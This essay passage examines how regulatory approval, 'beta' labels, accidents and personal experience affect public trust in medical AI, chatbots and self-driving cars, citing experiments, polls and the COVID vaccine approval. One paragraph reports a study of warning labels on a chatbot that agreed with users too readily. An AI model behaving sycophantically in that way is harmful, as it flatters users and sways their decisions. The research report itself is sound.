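Since people chose one visit from each pair, the 11-point difference means they picked an approved visit about 55.5% of the time and an unapproved one about 44.5%. Approval therefore had a clear effect but was far from decisive. A respected hospital's certificate had the same effect as the FDA's, which suggests that a company might get much of the effect on patients without FDA approval.

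If the effects add up, an approved AI as good as a general practitioner scores 30.2, while an unapproved one as good as a specialist scores 24.8. Approval would then be worth more to a company than improving its AI from general practitioner to specialist level. Performance also had a large effect on stated trust. According to Wighton (2026), in *Medical AI*, trust in the diagnosis was 0.68 points higher on a five-point scale when the AI was better than a specialist.

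In a real clinic, however, nobody tells the patient how the AI compares with a specialist. Approval could matter more there than in the experiment, because it may be the only sign of quality, or less, because patients rarely learn that an AI has approval or that the clinic uses AI at all. Bracic and colleagues chose a rash as a case of moderate risk, and people might weigh approval differently for cancer.

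A certificate for AI also has to mention AI, which can put people off. Patient Care Online (2025) reports an experiment in which 1,276 American adults rated doctors from advertisements. On one measure, doctors scored 3.61 when the advertisement did not mention AI, 3.32 when it mentioned AI for paperwork and 3.16 when it mentioned AI for diagnosis. A clinic that advertises its approved AI could lose more patients than the approval attracts.

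### Warnings and the word "beta"

Companies that release early often label their products "beta", a mild warning and the opposite of a certificate. None of the experiments above tested that label, but researchers have tested other warnings.

*Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) describes an experiment with 2,610 people and a chatbot that agreed with its users too readily. People saw either no label, a notice that they were dealing with an AI, a warning about this tendency, or a warning about its effects on people. The notice made no difference. The two warnings lowered trust in the chatbot's morals and competence, and people's stated likelihood of returning, by 0.11 to 0.18 standard deviations. Most of these changes were near or below the smallest effect the researchers had decided in advance would matter. The warnings had little effect on how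 much the chatbot's advice swayed people.

If a beta label works the same way, the company loses very little trust by using it, and the label protects customers even less. Drivers may read it, say they will be careful, and rely on the software as much as before.

Tesla's own history can't isolate the effect of the wording. The company replaced "beta" with "supervised" in its software's name in spring 2024 but halved the subscription price within weeks, so either could explain any change in sales. A company with a similar product could test the effect cheaply by showing the word to a random half of new customers and recording how often each group had to be reminded to watch the road.

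### What Americans did after the vaccine approval

The best real-world test of how a regulator's approval affects the public comes from outside AI. The FDA authorized Pfizer's COVID-19 vaccine for emergency use in December 2020 and fully approved it on 23 August 2021. In between, pollsters asked unvaccinated Americans whether full approval would change their minds.

KFF, a health research organization, found in May 2021 that 32% of unvaccinated adults said full approval would make them more likely to get a vaccine. In June the figure was 31%, and it was 49% among people who had said they wanted to wait and see. KFF warned that these answers might reflect general worries about safety. Only 32% of adults knew no vaccine had full approval yet. The rest thought one did or weren't sure, so many of the people who said approval would matter to them can't have been following the approval process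 closely.

About 70 million American adults were still unvaccinated when the approval came. If 31% of them were open to persuasion, as the poll suggested, that was about 22 million people.

The first reports were encouraging. The Hill's *First vaccination doses up 17 percent since Pfizer approval* describes an ABC News analysis that found daily first doses rose from 404,000 in the week before approval to 473,000 a week later. If that rise had lasted into the second week of September, about 1.2 million more people would have received a first dose, or 5% of the 22 million.

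Approval does not explain all of that rise, because the Delta variant was filling hospitals at the time. Moderna's vaccine, which had only emergency authorization, is a rough control. KION's *Full FDA approval of Pfizer’s Covid-19 vaccine had only a modest impact* cites a government analysis in which daily Pfizer doses rose by 16% by 3 September and Moderna doses by 5%. Approval therefore probably accounts for at most 11 points of the Pfizer rise in those weeks. Those 11 points include doses given to people who had already decided to get vaccinated and chose Pfizer over Moderna. Such switching benefits a company but does not increase the number of people who trust vaccines.

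Researchers at the University of Utah used a stricter comparison. They estimated how many doses Americans would have received by 9 September if the trend from 25 July had continued, and compared that with the number recorded. Rodriguez (2022) reports that approval did not sway the unvaccinated, and ContagionLive's *Did Full FDA Approval of the Pfizer-BioNTech Vaccine Increase COVID-19 Vaccinations?* adds that first doses were given at lower rates after the decision. The Utah result probably differs from ABC's because vaccinations had been climbing earlier in the summer, which made the projection a higher baseline than the week before approval.

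*Did FDA approval impact COVID-19 vaccine acceptance?*, in Contemporary Pediatrics, describes a poll that followed individuals and supports the same conclusion. Researchers had sorted respondents into those ready to be vaccinated, hesitating or refusing. Between 24 August and 9 September, 19 people reported a first dose.

The vaccine is an imperfect stand-in for an AI product. The emergency authorization already rested on a trial of more than 40,000 people, so full approval gave the public little new information. By then, most people who trusted the vaccine had taken it, and those still unvaccinated had declined it even after watching others receive more than 200 million doses of Pfizer's alone. The comparison is therefore weak evidence about a certificate issued before anyone can use a product, and much stronger evidence about one issued late. If a regulator certified ChatGPT tomorrow, I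 doubt that many of the people who avoid it would start using it.

Approval of the vaccine did change behavior through mandates. Within days, the Pentagon ordered American troops to get vaccinated, and some employers had tied their own mandates to full approval. Approval of medical AI likewise affects adoption mostly through insurers and hospitals.

### Fear of self-driving cars before and after accidents

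AAA, the American motoring organization, has asked drivers for years whether they would be afraid to ride in a fully self-driving car. It later added "unsure" to the published answers, so the early and late figures aren't directly comparable.

| Survey | Afraid | Unsure | Would trust it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Early 2017 | 78% | | |
| Late 2017 | 63% | | |
| April 2018 | 73% | | |
| January 2019 | 71% | | |
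| Early 2021 | 54% | 32% | 14% |
| Early 2022 | 55% | 30% | 15% |
| Early 2023 | 68% | 23% | 9% |
| Early 2024 | 66% | 25% | 9% |
| Early 2025 | 61% | 26% | 13% |

Two fatal accidents happened in March 2018, during the period these surveys cover. A self-driving Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg, a pedestrian in Arizona (Lampinen, *Experience vs headlines*), and a driver using Tesla's Autopilot also died. Fear rose ten points between the surveys before and after Herzberg's death, more than the sampling error of polls this size, but the rise can't be attributed to the Uber crash alone. Nine months later fear had fallen by only two points, which could be noise. Because the survey's answer options later changed, it is impossible to tell when, or whether, fear returned to 63%.

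No similar rise in fear followed the Cruise accident of October 2023. Fear stood at 68% at the start of that year and 66% at the start of the next. The biggest jump in the later series, from 55% to 68%, came before the Cruise crash and didn't follow any single accident as well known. It may reflect a year of news about Tesla's crashes and recalls, though the survey can't show that.

The difference could arise because Herzberg was the first pedestrian killed by a self-driving car, so people learned less from later accidents. It could also arise because the victim in the Cruise accident survived. Two accidents are too few to tell whether either explanation is right.

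The figures also show only a loose link between stated fear and use. About six in ten drivers were afraid in early 2025, but Waymo's paid rides kept growing through that year. Xiaomi's orders also held up after its fatal crash. A company doesn't need the average person to trust its product. In August 2025, Slingshot Strategies polled more than 8,000 Americans about Tesla's supervised software. Only 14% said it made them more likely to buy a Tesla, 35% said less likely, and 48% thought it should be illegal. Fourteen percent of American adults is about 36 million people, roughly 20 times the number who now pay for the software worldwide.

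The other 86% still matter, because they vote, serve on juries and share the road. Low public trust may therefore do more to cause a backlash than to reduce sales. People's opinions of Tesla also partly reflect their opinions of Elon Musk, so a poll that names the company is a poor measure of how they view early release.

### Riders and non-riders

In 2025 the market research company J.D. Power found that 76% of Americans who had ridden in a robotaxi were confident in fully self-driving vehicles, compared with 20% of those who hadn't.

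This could mean that riding builds trust, or that trusting people go first. Suppose that 20% of people were confident to begin with and that riding changed nobody's mind. For 76% of riders to be confident, a confident person would have to be about 13 times as likely to ride as anyone else:

(0.2 × 13) / (0.2 × 13 + 0.8 × 1) ≈ 0.76

Confident people being thirteen times as likely to ride is a large difference, but not an absurd one for a service that frightens most people. If they were only four times as likely, half of the riders would have been confident before they got in, and riding would explain the other 26 points. The true ratio is probably between four and thirteen.

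Asking the same people before and after a ride removes part of the problem. Shi, Wang and colleagues (2021) did this with a real automated car in *The effect of ride experience on changing opinions toward autonomous vehicle safety* and found that age, income and earlier experience were associated with how opinions changed. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2024) took participants on driverless cars in commercial service in China and asked about trust and how much they would pay. In a London trial described in DG Cities' *Is the public ready for self-driving cars?*, members of the public rode through a busy neighborhood with two trained staff aboard.

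These designs still rely on volunteers, who are more curious and probably less afraid than other people. The rides also went well. An experiment can't ethically give people a bad ride, so it can measure only the effect of good rides on trust. In London, passengers may have trusted the safety driver more than the car.

Citywide polls avoid the selection bias of surveying only people who chose to ride. GrowSF, a local political group, found that 44% of San Francisco voters supported driverless cars there in September 2023, a month before the Cruise crash. By July 2025, support had reached 67%. Over almost the same period, the share of American drivers who would trust a self-driving car rose from 9% to 13%. The questions differ, since it's easier to allow a car on the street than to get into one. Even so, the 23-point gain in San Francisco, compared with four points nationally, suggests that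 living around robotaxis makes people more accepting of them, including people who have never ridden in one.

Opinion in San Francisco also recovered from an accident on the city's own streets, which a national poll could hardly register. Cruise's departure may explain part of the recovery. Its cars had blocked traffic and fire engines, and voters who disliked them no longer had to put up with them. By 2025, "driverless cars" in San Francisco meant Waymo. The regulator may have helped the public tell the two companies apart by suspending Cruise and leaving Waymo on the road.

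### Medical AI and chatbots

Americans have become more worried about AI while using more of it. Pew Research Center found that the share of adults more concerned than excited about AI in daily life rose from 37% in 2021 to 50% in 2025, and that the share who had ever used ChatGPT rose from 18% in 2023 to 34% in 2025.

The University of Melbourne and the accounting firm KPMG found the same pattern in other countries. They surveyed more than 48,000 people in 47 countries around the end of 2024. In the 17 countries they had also surveyed before ChatGPT's release, the share of people willing to rely on AI fell from 52% to 43%, even though many more people now worked with it. Across all 47 countries, two thirds of people used AI regularly, but fewer than half were willing to trust it.

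Experience therefore doesn't always raise trust. Frequent chatbot users have seen chatbots make things up, whereas people who take a robotaxi to work usually get there without trouble. Use may also grow because employers and search engines introduce AI to people who didn't choose it.

Medicine shows the same gap between opinion and behavior. In a survey published in 2025, Paige Nong and Jodyn Platt found that about two thirds of American adults had little trust in their health system to use AI responsibly. Those health systems mostly use AI devices that the FDA has authorized. In a 2024 poll, KFF found that 56% of people who used AI weren't confident that chatbots gave accurate health information. Yet tens of millions of people ask ChatGPT about their health every day. Getting a free answer at any hour doesn't require much trust, because the user can ignore it, as many presumably do.

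China's filing rule for chatbots, a form of prior approval, may not explain why people there trust AI. The communications firm Edelman found in its 2025 survey that 72% of people in China trusted AI, compared with 32% in the United States. But India and Nigeria, which have no such rule, were also among the most trusting countries in the Melbourne survey. People in emerging economies tend to trust AI more than people in rich ones, perhaps because they expect more from it. People in China may also hesitate to criticize a technology that their government promotes. A fairer test would survey a country before and after it adopted a filing rule and compare the change with that in a similar country without one.

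### Approval and experience

Approval gives people a reason to trust a product they haven't tried, but once they have tried it, they mostly go by how it performed. In an experiment by Tausch and colleagues, the certificate and the proof made no measurable difference. After people had decided how much to invest, the researchers told half of them that the adviser had earned 10% a year for five years and the other half that it had lost 3% a year. Trust was then 1.25 standard deviations higher among those whose money had grown.

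In an online study, 644 people used an AI that identifies bacterial infestations and saw its mistakes for themselves. Before use, people trusted a certified system somewhat more than an uncertified one (3.53 against 3.19) and were slightly less watchful with it (3.67 against 3.87). After use, the system's reliability was the main influence on trust, and the certificate had no direct effect. These results come from *Certified But Imperfect*, a summary by OwnYourAI, a company that sells AI consulting.

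The certificate did have an indirect effect. An unreliable system disappointed people more if it was certified, and their trust fell further. Tausch and colleagues had looked for the same effect after a failed investment and found no clear sign of it. If the effect is real, a company that certifies a mediocre product may end up with less trust than one that releases the same product with modest claims.

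The drop in watchfulness is more worrying for supervised driving, because the software is safe only while the driver watches the road. European drivers who know that a government authority approved Tesla's software might watch less closely than Americans who know that nobody did.

Experience can mislead people too. Participants in Tausch and colleagues' experiment read that the markets had helped cause the gain or loss, but they changed their opinion of the adviser anyway. The same problem is more dangerous with driving software. If the software makes one dangerous mistake every 1,000 miles, as in the earlier example, about 81% of new owners who drive 30 miles a day would see no such mistake in their first week, and they would trust the software more than they should.

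Personal experience tells people almost nothing about the risk of harms rarer than that. A commuter who has taken 500 safe rides in a robotaxi knows that it is comfortable and usually arrives, but has learned next to nothing about how often robotaxis kill people. A regulator that sees every crash in the fleet knows far more about that risk than any passenger, but passengers base their trust mostly on their own rides.
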